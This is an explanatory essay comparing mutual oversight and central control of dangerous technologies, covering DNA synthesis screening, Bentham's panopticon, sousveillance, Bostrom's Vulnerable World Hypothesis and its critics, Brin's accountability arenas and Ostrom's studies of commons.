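# Mutual oversight of powerful technologies: reciprocal accountability and citizen monitoring as alternatives to central control

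## What does it mean to control a technology by mutual watching?

Mutual oversight is a way of controlling a dangerous technology in which many parties watch one another and can punish wrongdoers, with no single authority in charge of the watching. Its advocates are concerned with technologies that could let a few people do enormous harm, such as engineered pathogens or molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of objects molecule by molecule. The usual alternative is a central regime, in which one authority watches the technology and enforces the rules, and no body of equal power can check it.

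Mutual oversight takes two forms, which are often used together. In reciprocal accountability, parties with different interests, such as rival firms or states, can observe, criticise and sanction one another. In participatory monitoring, citizens or users outside the controlling body observe how others use a service or technology.

A benchtop DNA synthesiser prints custom DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, and someone could misuse it to print parts of a pathogen. Suppose one national agency controls these machines. It licenses every machine, and each machine sends it the sequence its owner wants to print. Staff compare the sequence with a list of dangerous ones, and if they find a match, they lock the machine and call the police. Owners never see one another's requests or the agency's decisions. If an official approves a friend's order without checking it, or reads the requests to learn what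 the friend's competitors are working on, nobody outside the agency has the records to notice.

Now suppose that no agency has that feed. The maker checks each buyer before it ships a machine, and rival makers test whether those checks work. The firm that sells the chemicals notices a customer buying far more than its declared work needs. Another laboratory reads the group's papers and wonders what it uses the machine for. A neighbour asks about the deliveries, and a reporter telephones. Any of these people may be mistaken, and most can do little more than refuse a sale, publish a complaint or call the police. A patient wrongdoer might get past them all. But the same people might also notice if a maker skipped its checks or a police officer ignored a call.

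### Four jobs

Any system of control has to get four jobs done. Someone has to see what people do with the technology. Someone has to judge whether it breaks a rule. Someone has to impose a sanction, which means any cost that falls on the party at fault, from lost reputation to arrest. And someone has to check the checker, that is, find out whether the people who see, judge and punish do so honestly and well. A monitor is anyone who checks another party's conduct, whether an official, a rival, a firm or a citizen. In the case of the synthesiser, the jobs fall out like this:

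| Job | Central regime | Mutual oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The agency, through its feed from every machine | Makers, suppliers, rival laboratories, neighbours, reporters |
| Judging | Agency staff, against a list they keep | Each monitor alone, then whomever that monitor can persuade |
| Sanctioning | The agency, which locks the machine or calls the police | Sellers who refuse, colleagues who object in public, police who act on a report |
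| Checking the checker | The agency's own superiors | The other monitors |

Many people can share the work of watching, but fewer can judge what they see, since an ordinary neighbour cannot interpret a DNA sequence. The power of arrest can hardly be shared at all, and a society that leaves arrest to its police will still need them under mutual oversight. Central control and mutual oversight differ most in how they check the overseers. A central agency may have an internal inspector and a minister above it, but they belong to the same chain of command.

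Central control is vulnerable to capture, in which a monitor comes to serve the party it should check or some other narrow interest, because an authority without equals offers a single place to apply pressure. Mutual watching is vulnerable to free-riding, in which people leave the work to others while sharing the benefit. The chemical supplier and the rival laboratory, for example, each assume that the other will call the police. Both designs must also deal with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in making a case for strong central control, calls the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. Since fear of punishment does not deter them, stopping them depends on someone noticing them early.

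### Holding a technology and watching its use

Deciding who may hold a technology is separate from deciding who watches its use, though arguments about control often treat them as one choice. A state could let any laboratory own a DNA synthesiser and still centralise oversight by requiring every sequence to go to one agency. It could also license only three laboratories but spread oversight by opening them to one another's inspectors and to the press. *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a 2023 report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, touches on both choices when it recommends that makers rigorously screen customers who want to buy the machines and those who want to use them.

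The futurist Jamais Cascio's four scenarios for nanotechnology, two of which Foresight's *Nanotechnology* quotes at length, differ along two axes. One runs from centralised to distributed rule-making. The other runs from precautionary use, which waits until the risks are clear, to proactionary use, which goes ahead and deals with problems as they arise. Cascio calls the combination of distributed rules and proactionary use "Open Source Heaven/Open Source Apocalypse", a single scenario with two possible endings. In the happy ending, wide access to the technology means that more people can recognise an accident or a threat and respond to it. In the other, angry individuals destroy things without warning, from anywhere. The public has the technology in both endings, so the difference between them is whether other people notice the misuse and can act in time.

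Cascio is inclined to be optimistic about open access, and points out that half-closed projects leak to determined wrongdoers sooner than to the people who might defend against them. But Cascio concedes that humanity would not last long if everyone knew how to build a device that destroys the planet at the push of a button. When a technology is that dangerous, mutual watching cannot make it safe for many people to have it.

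The scenario that combines distributed rules with precautionary use, "We Are As Gods, So We Might As Well Get Good At It", comes closest to full mutual oversight. In it, individuals who want to use the technology for personal power have to face a knowledgeable public, and so do states that try to take control away from their citizens. Cascio thinks it is the least likely of the four scenarios. In both distributed scenarios, the public can watch because it has access to the technology, which shows why people confuse having a technology with overseeing it. Access helps with oversight, but not everyone needs it. A laboratory with its own synthesiser can judge a rival's work without everyone else owning one.

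Monitoring how a technology is used does not have to mean watching every use. An audit log records who used a system, when and for what stated reason, so that someone can check the use afterwards. Tripwire monitoring automatically checks encrypted data and reveals something only when an agreed condition is met. Either tool can serve a central agency or a crowd of monitors, so the choice between designs depends on who can read the log and who agreed on the condition.

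### From Bentham's prison to the camera phone

The best-known plan for central surveillance included an element of mutual oversight. In *Panopticon, or, the Inspection-House*, a series of letters published in 1791, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a circular prison with cells around the rim and an inspector's lodge in the middle. Blinds and partitions kept prisoners from telling whether anyone was in the lodge, so each had to behave as though the inspector were watching. The head keeper could watch the under-keepers just as easily, and Bentham offered this as an answer to the old Roman question of who will guard the guardians.

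That answer leaves open who watches the head keeper, and for this Bentham relied on the public. People would visit to see a relative or out of curiosity, and their motives did not matter. They would act as the keeper's assistants while the keeper was faithful, and as "witnesses and judges" if not. Bentham wanted the doors open to "the great open committee of the tribunal of the world". A magistrate in an ordinary prison had to go through as many as nine hundred cells one by one, while the staff tidied the worst of them and coached the inmates, but the building would let a visitor see everything at once from the lodge. Because people would visit for their own reasons, the scheme also avoids free-riding, since nobody has to be public-spirited to turn up. One weakness is that Bentham allowed for "necessary regulations" at the door, and whoever writes those regulations can decide what visitors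 see. The authorities rejected the prison after years of delay, so Bentham never got to test the idea there.

The best-known modern statement of the idea is *The Transparent Society* (1998), in which the science-fiction writer David Brin calls it "reciprocal transparency". He argues that surveillance threatens freedom more when too few people control it than when many do. In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) introduced the title word to describe ordinary people recording or observing those in authority. It comes from the French *sous* (below) and *veiller* (to watch). Their leading example was George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, which brought the officers to trial, though a court still had to judge them.

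Mann and his students had also tried sousveillance on purpose. In 2001 they gave five street performances in a large Canadian city with wearable computers, cameras and projectors. Passers-by mostly accepted a stranger filming them and projecting their image onto the pavement, especially if a web address made it look like advertising. Shop staff objected, most strongly in places with the most cameras of their own. In one shop, staff told a visitor with a hidden camera that the dark domes on the ceiling were temperature sensors. Yet staff often relented when the wearer seemed to have no choice, for instance when the device would not come off or the wearer complained loudly into a headset to a distant "boss". When asked to justify their own cameras, clerks pointed to managers, managers to head office, and head office to the insurers.

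The inventor of the equipment staged these encounters without a comparison group or a tally of reactions, so they are only suggestive anecdotes. Still, they suggest a problem for mutual oversight, because staff tolerated a camera that seemed to be under another organisation's control but resisted a citizen who was acting freely. Mann and colleagues had a separate word, "coveillance", for watching between equals, and they counted one large corporation's monitoring of another as a high-level form of it, which is close to reciprocal accountability. They also warned that if everybody watches everybody, this may only serve those who already hold power.

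Thomsen (2019), in *The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance*, questions the need for the new vocabulary and defines surveillance as observation of a person that is extensive enough, aims at information about that person, and is suited to getting it. On this definition, surveillance by someone with less power is still surveillance. A lone Swedish agent who shadows KGB officers in Moscow is conducting surveillance, and so is a poor photographer who stakes out a film star. The objection succeeds against anyone who treats sousveillance as the opposite of surveillance. It is weaker against using the word as a label for one direction of surveillance, and direction matters when the aim is to check those who oversee others.

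Cascio began writing in 2003 about a "participatory panopticon", in which citizens with networked cameras record one another as well as the authorities. The entry *participatory panopticon* in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, traces the phrase to 1999, when it was used more pessimistically to describe bank customers handing over records of themselves for the convenience of cash machines. Cascio's version was hopeful, and Treder (2009), in *Participatory Panopticon's Bumpy Road*, shared the hope on condition that individuals keep the recordings and that neither governments nor corporations monopolise them. Treder describes a priest who was arrested after filming how police treated minorities. The police report mentioned an "unknown shiny silver object", but on the priest's video an officer asks why there is a camera on him.

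Cascio admits in *BANI and the Participatory Panopticon* (2023) to having expected people to use always-on wearable recorders, when phones turned out to be enough. By Cascio's account, citizens' videos changed attitudes to police violence and pushed police forces to adopt body cameras. But attempts to change the law on police accountability mostly failed, so millions of people became able to watch the police without gaining much power to sanction them.

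### Mixed systems

Real arrangements seldom match either design, as the trade in synthetic DNA shows. Most customers still order their DNA from a company. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, looks into the customer, and then fulfils, delays or rejects the order. The seller therefore monitors, judges and sanctions the buyer. In 2009 leading firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). Buyers also have a part, since California's two public university systems built a dashboard of suppliers that meet the consortium's criteria. Purchasers can use the dashboard to request a supplier's attestation (Johns Hopkins Center for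 Health Security, *Key Policies*).

Screening for biosecurity is only partly a form of reciprocal accountability, because each firm screens its own orders and its attestation is only its own word. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, written from inside the industry, calls for a central authority to check these firms through a single federal standard with audits and consequences.

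US policy on screening has changed repeatedly. An earlier federal framework expected makers of benchtop nucleic acid synthesizers to screen customers, report worrying orders and keep records. An executive order in May 2025 set a 90-day deadline to revise or replace that framework, but the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the deadline passed without new guidance. A newer policy covers only federally funded science, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close the gap. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends enforceable national rules and a larger industry of third-party screeners, and lists regulatory capture among the risks. Under this arrangement, the state would make the rules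 and private firms would do much of the monitoring.

In this trade, unlike in Bentham's prison, openness can help wrongdoers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want "strategic ambiguity", so that a wrongdoer cannot easily work out which provider might let an order through. Publishing the name of a careless provider puts pressure on that provider but also shows wrongdoers where to order. Even a public list of good providers gives them a clue, because a provider missing from it may be careless.

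How central a regime is also depends on the country from which it is viewed. An American agency with full powers over American suppliers would be a central regulator to a laboratory in Boston, but a foreign body without authority to a supplier in Shenzhen. This matters because a single lax supplier anywhere can undo the precautions of the rest, and China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, by ChinaTalk's figure.

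## Why do some argue for one central authority, and what do critics answer?

A single careless DNA supplier anywhere can undo the precautions of all the others, so some argue for an authority that reaches every supplier. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the fullest argument for such an authority. Bostrom argues that civilisation could survive certain inventions only with far stronger policing and global governance than it has now, and that nobody can be confident such inventions will never come. He does not claim that the world needs a global police force today.

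### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a piece of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If governments had banned physics, physicists would have wondered about the reason, and some would have guessed correctly.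 In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, a few cities are destroyed, and governments might then confiscate glass and batteries and shoot people for owning them.

Nuclear weapons might have been easier to build, because the expense lay in the materials and engineering rather than the energy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money.

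Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. States also cannot reliably settle the gravest problems among themselves. People's motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

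He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could do this, and they call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | Policing that stops attackers before they act |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by using a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | A global authority that can bind states |
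| 2b | Many people each gain by doing a little damage | A much worse version of global warming | Rules that every state enforces |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that careful people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before first use, with no one else rushing in |

Type 1 depends on both how easy the weapon is to make and how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If the same effort could produce a germ that kills billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would last only a few years.

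### Why the threat of punishment is not enough

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds each only a partial solution. Halting all invention would mean permanent stagnation, which he considers a catastrophe in itself. Slowing the most dangerous research makes sense but mostly delays the danger. Secrecy fails when someone else makes the same discovery, and controlling materials fails when they are already widely available.

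Deterrence fails too, because members of the residual accept the consequences for themselves. Even if every attacker were certain to be caught, some would still attack, and the arrest would come after the city was destroyed.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If the police stop 99% of them, 80 get through. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the population is 1.2 billion deaths, so those 80 would each have to kill 15 million people on average to reach it.

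| Share of attackers stopped | Attackers who succeed | Deaths per attack that reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 150,000 |
| 99% | 80 | 15 million |
| 99.9% | 8 | 150 million |
| 99.99% | Fewer than 1 on average | 1.5 billion |

Whether 99% is good enough therefore depends on the weapon. Eighty bombs that each killed a million people would be horrific, but they would kill 1% of humanity, and civilisation might well recover. With a germ that kills billions, every attack would have to be stopped.

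The one-in-a-million figure is not based on a survey, and the calculation assumes that all 8,000 people have the means and skill to attack. If only one person in a hundred could get the technology, and the 8,000 were no more likely than anyone else to get it, 80 attackers would remain before the police had done anything. In that case, restricting access to a technology can reduce the number of attackers as much as catching 99% of the people who would misuse it.

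Making people less hateful or less desperate could shrink the residual, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number of attackers needed falls between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10% of a range spanning three to six powers of ten.

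The same reasoning applies to policing. Even stopping 99% of attackers would remove only about half the risk, because it covers two of the roughly 3.9 powers of ten between 1 and 8,000. This is why Bostrom asks for prevention of "extremely high reliability" and thinks ordinary policing cannot supply it.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such prevention might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. When something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can talk to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors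 cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, the system could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1% of world GDP, or about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. He adds that savings from reducing ordinary crime might more than cover this. The $140 is an assumption, not a forecast, and it would buy only a few hours of a worker's time, so software would have to do nearly all the monitoring. If the software wrongly flagged each person just once a year, officers would receive about 22 million false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take some 450,000 people working eight-hour shifts, which is a large but not impossible number.

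In the vignette, AI and human overseers also monitor everything the officers do, though Bostrom does not say who those overseers would answer to. The software blurs intimate body parts, and the system can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. In a footnote, he suggests that the system could send an anonymized version of a suspicious feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens and give the authorities the full version only if at least ten voted to investigate.

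This adds some participatory monitoring to a central regime, but it checks only one step. The hundred citizens decide whether officers may see a suspect's identity, but they never see what the officers do next. They may also be poor judges of the cases that matter most. If only one viewer in twenty could tell that a laboratory procedure was dangerous, the vote would fall short of ten about 97 times in 100.

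Later in the paper, Bostrom sketches "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information the job required, an idea close to tripwire monitoring. If those parties were truly independent and any of them could stop the system, it would no longer be a fully central regime, because equals could check it. Bostrom leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

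### Why a world authority, and why in advance

Policing within each country does not solve the problem of states that have reasons to strike first. It may even make that problem worse, since the bloodiest wars have relied on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people. Bostrom's answer is an authority that can forbid every state to use the weapon, inspect as intrusively as necessary and perhaps keep its own arsenal. Most of the scientists who built the atomic bomb favoured something similar, such as the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy, but they had little influence by then.

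The same authority would have to deal with a country that refused to watch its citizens. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, one state that refused because its constitution protected privacy would endanger everybody. Bostrom compares such a state, however well run in other ways, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

Bostrom doubts there would be time to build the surveillance system after a black ball appears. States have failed for decades to abolish nuclear weapons, although all sides accepted the danger. But a blogger could make a dangerous recipe public in an afternoon by explaining what a published experiment makes possible. So he considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, though he concedes that this carries a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

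Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance and world government. He says almost nothing about their drawbacks because he thinks people already know them, and he warns readers not to take this silence as a judgement that the drawbacks are weak. The hypothesis adds one reason in favour of both, and its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. That reason applies only to acts that nearly everyone condemns.

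Bostrom does not want constant surveillance for every danger. Emissions take years to build up, so courts and regulators can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. For slow, cumulative damage, he accepts the after-the-fact accountability on which mutual oversight mostly relies. The first practical steps he proposes are also modest, and include better tracking of biological materials, background checks in some laboratories, and leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers.

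### What if the authority itself goes wrong?

The most common objection is that a world authority would be a single point of failure. Bostrom himself warns that an authority captured by a pernicious ideology might never again allow the experiments that could reveal something better. Repeating the objection therefore only points out a drawback he already acknowledges. To answer his argument, a critic has to show that such a failure is likely, that it would be as bad as the disaster the authority was meant to prevent, or that the authority would not prevent the disaster.

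The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* accepts that small groups may soon be able to kill enormous numbers of people, but argues that a world government is also made up of individuals, and that the greater its power, the more ruthless the people who compete for it. Half a million monitoring officers chosen at random would probably include nobody from Bostrom's one in a million, but officers who had fought for the job would not be a random sample. Even honest officials who reached the top could face threats and extortion from people who wanted their place.

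Automation would remove a further safeguard, because people sometimes refuse an order to shoot and drones do not. The Foresight paper describes such refusals as critical to safety. It also warns that an attempt to establish a world government could start the war it was supposed to prevent, since a state that expected a rival to take over the world might attack while it still could. This last objection does answer Bostrom's argument, at least where several states have nuclear weapons. It has less force against a regime that states join gradually and by consent.

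Capture would matter less if a bad regime eventually fell, but a post on Econlib (2005), an economics website, argues that a world regime might not. It says totalitarian states are most fragile when leadership changes. While free countries exist, a dictatorship has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no free countries beside it. The post concludes that movement towards world government is the great political danger. If that is right, lock-in could be as serious as the catastrophes Bostrom fears, because it too could last indefinitely.

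*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related argument that governments have historically come closest to causing devastation on Bostrom's scale. By its figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodians, though it acknowledges that neither reaches 15% of the world. But a global surveillance state would need to crush dissent to survive, and it would have reason to hold back any invention that created new centres of power. It would also want the most destructive weapons for itself, so it might seek out black balls. This is informed speculation about a kind of state that has never existed, though each step has precedents in smaller states.

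The essay also questions whether a world state would use its power well. Most governments could tax carbon, but few do, and many subsidise fossil fuels. Bostrom tends to infer what an authority would do from what it could do. The gap between the two is widest for problems like emissions, where powerful groups profit from the harm, and narrower for mass murder by private individuals, which hardly any lobby supports.

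David Brin, whose case for reciprocal transparency Bostrom's critics often echo, questions whether a central regime could do the work at all. He holds that rule by a small elite has been the normal form of government through most of history, and that it is stable because the elite can silence the people below them. But people need criticism to learn of mistakes they cannot see for themselves, so rulers who silence their critics also miss their own errors.

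If the Panopticon's software failed to recognise one kind of dangerous laboratory work, a junior officer who noticed would have to tell superiors that their system did not work, and nobody outside would have the recordings to prove it. Hierarchies do correct some technical faults, especially frequent ones that everyone can see, but the first visible sign of this fault might be an epidemic. A regime that has to stop more than 99.9% of attackers could easily fail because of such a gap, so Brin's point, if it is right, counts against Bostrom's proposal by Bostrom's own standard.

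Defenders of global institutions reply that this way of counting is lopsided. *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, includes the complaint that people notice the visible crimes of governments and overlook the harm that comes from having none. It claims, for example, that the average person suffered less from Stalin's worst excesses than from living without a government in Somalia. The comparison is a fair warning that weak government can be dangerous, but it does not settle the dispute over world government, since the alternative to one government is usually many governments rather than none.

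### Hanson's argument about collective suicide

The economist Robin Hanson has a different worry, that a world government might choose to destroy humanity. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A civilisation that hopes to last millions of years needs a far longer run, and under a single government one bad period could end it.

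A reader of the blog calculated that a world government with the same yearly chance of suicide as an individual, about 13 in 100,000, would have a 98.7% chance of surviving a century but only a 26% chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over a long enough period.

Other readers objected that governments change their minds more slowly than people do, and that elections and legislatures exist partly to slow them down. They also pointed out that most historical mass suicides followed a lost battle, and a government without enemies would not face one. The most serious objection is that the United States and Russia may already be able to kill nearly everyone, in which case fewer governments might be safer.

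This last objection depends on how far the damage would spread. Suppose there were nine governments, the number that have nuclear weapons, and each carried the risk in the reader's calculation. If each could destroy only itself, the chance that all nine would do so together would be negligible, and many governments would be far safer than one. If each could destroy the whole world, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 30% with nine governments and 87% with one. Hanson's argument therefore favours many governments only as long as none of them can destroy the others. Under that condition it answers Bostrom directly, because it compares one risk of extinction with another.

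Hanson does not think the danger is close. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that present forms of government are not capable of managing the whole world, and that a world government based on them would probably not last long. He worries more about a competent world government with bad goals. His example is futarchy, a system he proposed in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself while pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, even as humanity slowly dwindled.

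### Is the world really vulnerable?

Some critics doubt the hypothesis itself. Hanson's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) is a sceptical response to an early version of Bostrom's paper. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes a longer, optimistic case that technologies can be antidotes to one another, as vaccines are to germs. If every black ball has an antidote in the urn, drawing more balls at once raises the chance that the antidote arrives in time. A surveillance state that slows invention may then leave people defenceless for longer.

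The weak point in the essay's reply is its "if". The essay supports this condition with an underived estimate that there is no more than about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. It also assumes that a world with every possible technology would be stable, which is close to assuming that Bostrom is wrong. The reply succeeds where protection is cheap and quick, but an antidote has to arrive before the damage is done, so it does little against a weapon that kills within hours.

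The rival view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that such unstoppable recipes are extremely unlikely to exist, even if governance stays as it is. He took this for granted for most of his life but now doubts it. No experiment can settle whether it is true, because the claim covers all possible technologies, and their danger depends on what else exists at the time. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes.

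Surveillance could also create some of the attackers it was meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković suggests that oppression creates people who want to destroy the world, which would enlarge the residual. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and even if the effect is real, surveillance could still reduce the number of attackers who get through. A system that stopped 99% of attackers would let more through than no system at all only if it increased the residual more than a hundredfold. For a system that stopped half, more than doubling the residual would be enough. Ćirković's warning therefore applies most to incomplete surveillance, which offends people without catching many attackers.

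Ćirković also objects to picturing invention as a blind draw from an urn. Engineers build on earlier technologies, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which and identify the black balls, the catastrophic technologies, before anyone develops them. Such a map would help both a central regime and a system of mutual oversight, but it would also show an attacker which technologies to pursue.

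The two sides are fairly close on the next practical steps. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* grants that more policing of nuclear weapons and other existing dangers might do some good, and Bostrom recommends starting with such measures. They disagree about whether to build a general power of surveillance before anyone knows what danger it would be needed for.

Some of Bostrom's critics would still use surveillance. The Foresight critics say that guarding against future biotechnology and nanotechnology may require watching on an "unprecedented" scale. They want many mutually suspicious parties to run the system, so that each can detect when another goes rogue and join the rest in stopping it. Nielsen asks whether surveillance could come with strong guarantees of liberty, and finds some encouragement in how badly past systems were designed. Most had little outside oversight and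 no effective competition, and they seldom gave any of the work to people with different motives.

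## How is watching one another supposed to stop misuse?

Bostrom's critics want people with different motives to do the watching, and David Brin gives the fullest account of why that might work. In his short 1998 essay *Akademos*, Brin extends his point about rulers who silence their critics to people in general. He argues that few people are mature enough to hold themselves accountable, but their opponents have every reason to look for their mistakes. When everyone is free to criticise everyone else, people's rivals give them correction they would never have asked for.

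Rivalry alone could just as easily produce a feud. Brin, in *Disputation Arenas* (2000), argues that four "accountability arenas" make it useful: science, the courts, democracy and markets. The people in them pursue their own interests, but the rules make cheating harder and let the better theory or product win much of the time. Rivals prepare in private, then have to meet in the open, at a conference, a trial, an election or a shop, where other people can compare what they offer.

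Brin likens society's critics to the immune system's T-cells. The body has no plan of its healthy self to check against, but many of these cells roam it, each alert for something different, so when one misses a threat, another may catch it.

Brin writes that for every crisis that takes people by surprise, they seem to have avoided a thousand because somebody warned them in time. That ratio is a guess, since disasters that never happened are hard to count. He also admits that the arenas are slow, and that a good theory or law may face many trials before it prevails. A society can tolerate slow correction if it survives its early mistakes, but one of Bostrom's black balls might not leave time for a second trial.

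### From a visible act to a sanction

Mutual watching can stop misuse only if the act leaves a trace that outsiders can see and that leads to a particular person. If a laboratory uses its benchtop synthesiser to print pieces of a dangerous virus, outsiders can't see the printing, but the chemicals are delivered and invoiced. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, reviewing Brin's *The Transparent Society* in Reason's *Nowhere to Hide?*, points out that when nobody can tell who caused a harm, the usual response is a blunt rule for everyone. California, for example, made owners replace every underground petrol tank because some tanks leak.

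Whoever sees the trace needs a reason to act on it. Brin says in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008) that free societies have often given people that reason by setting elites against each other, as when unions watch managers and tort lawyers watch corporations. Citizens with little influence of their own can pool it in campaigning organisations. In the synthesiser example, the chemical supplier does not want to be linked to an outbreak, and a rival laboratory might want the group to lose its grant.

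People tend to discount an accusation made by a rival, so the observer needs evidence that others can check, such as delivery records or the machine's audit log. Somebody then has to judge that evidence, because a complaint that circulates only among people who already dislike the laboratory settles nothing. Brin criticized the internet of 2000 on these grounds, since it had many places where allies could gather but hardly any where opponents had to answer each other. He proposed online debates in which each side would have to restate the other's position accurately enough to satisfy a jury, or be disqualified. For the laboratory, the judge might be a university safety committee or a court. If the judge finds a breach, suppliers can stop their deliveries, the funder can withdraw its money, or the police can make an arrest.

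Accusers have to be open to scrutiny too. A supplier might invent a complaint against a laboratory that had taken its business elsewhere. If the laboratory can see the complaint and the records behind it, it can expose the supplier. Brin compares this to a restaurant, where other diners can see anyone who leans over to eavesdrop. If paper screens separated the tables, the eavesdropper could listen unseen.

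A central regime could carry out every step except this last one, perhaps faster. The wearer of Bostrom's freedom tag never sees what the officers do with the recordings. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics suggests recording who reads whose data, so that a person could find out that an insurer had looked at their private files and sue. It argues that recording how others use information is much more achievable than preventing its misuse.

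Misuse goes unpunished if any one of five steps fails: the trace, the motive, the evidence, the judgement or the sanction. If each step worked nine times in ten, only 59% of misuses would end in a sanction.

### Commons whose users watch each other

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied a working version of this mechanism in fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation canals. Each user gains by taking more than a fair share, and many theorists assumed that users would ruin the resource unless a government or a private owner stopped them. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) examines communities that had kept a shared resource going for generations. The users, or guards who answered to them, monitored use and punished violations, and no outside authority took part in day-to-day enforcement.

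Ostrom found that rules in the communities she studied often made it easy for members to monitor one another, though theorists had expected free-riding to prevent this. Where farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, for example, the next farmer waits by the gate, eager to start. Because both farmers are there at the changeover, each can stop the other from taking extra time without making a special effort to keep watch.

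Other rules gave monitors a reason to do their job. Water guards in Spain kept part of the fines, and the users could dismiss a lazy guard. Irrigation societies in the Philippines compensated their officials with plots at the far end of the canal, where water runs short first, so officials who let others take too much ran short themselves. Monitoring was also useful because most people will follow a burdensome rule as long as others do, and farmers who check on their neighbours learn whether it still makes sense to comply.

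The punishments puzzled Ostrom, who had spent 15 years studying the police. According to the economics of crime, a penalty has to outweigh the gain from an offence, allowing for the chance of escape, in order to deter it. Yet in many of these communities the first fine was far too small to do that. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she explains the small fine as a message. The offender learns that someone noticed, that other cheats are therefore likely to be noticed too, and that the community still trusts them. Penalties rise for repeat offenders, in some places as far as banishment.

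*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested these ideas on 77 cases described by other researchers, although few of the cases had information on every principle.

| Condition | Communities that succeeded where it held | Communities that succeeded where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors were present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
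| Monitors were users or answered to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties rose with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |

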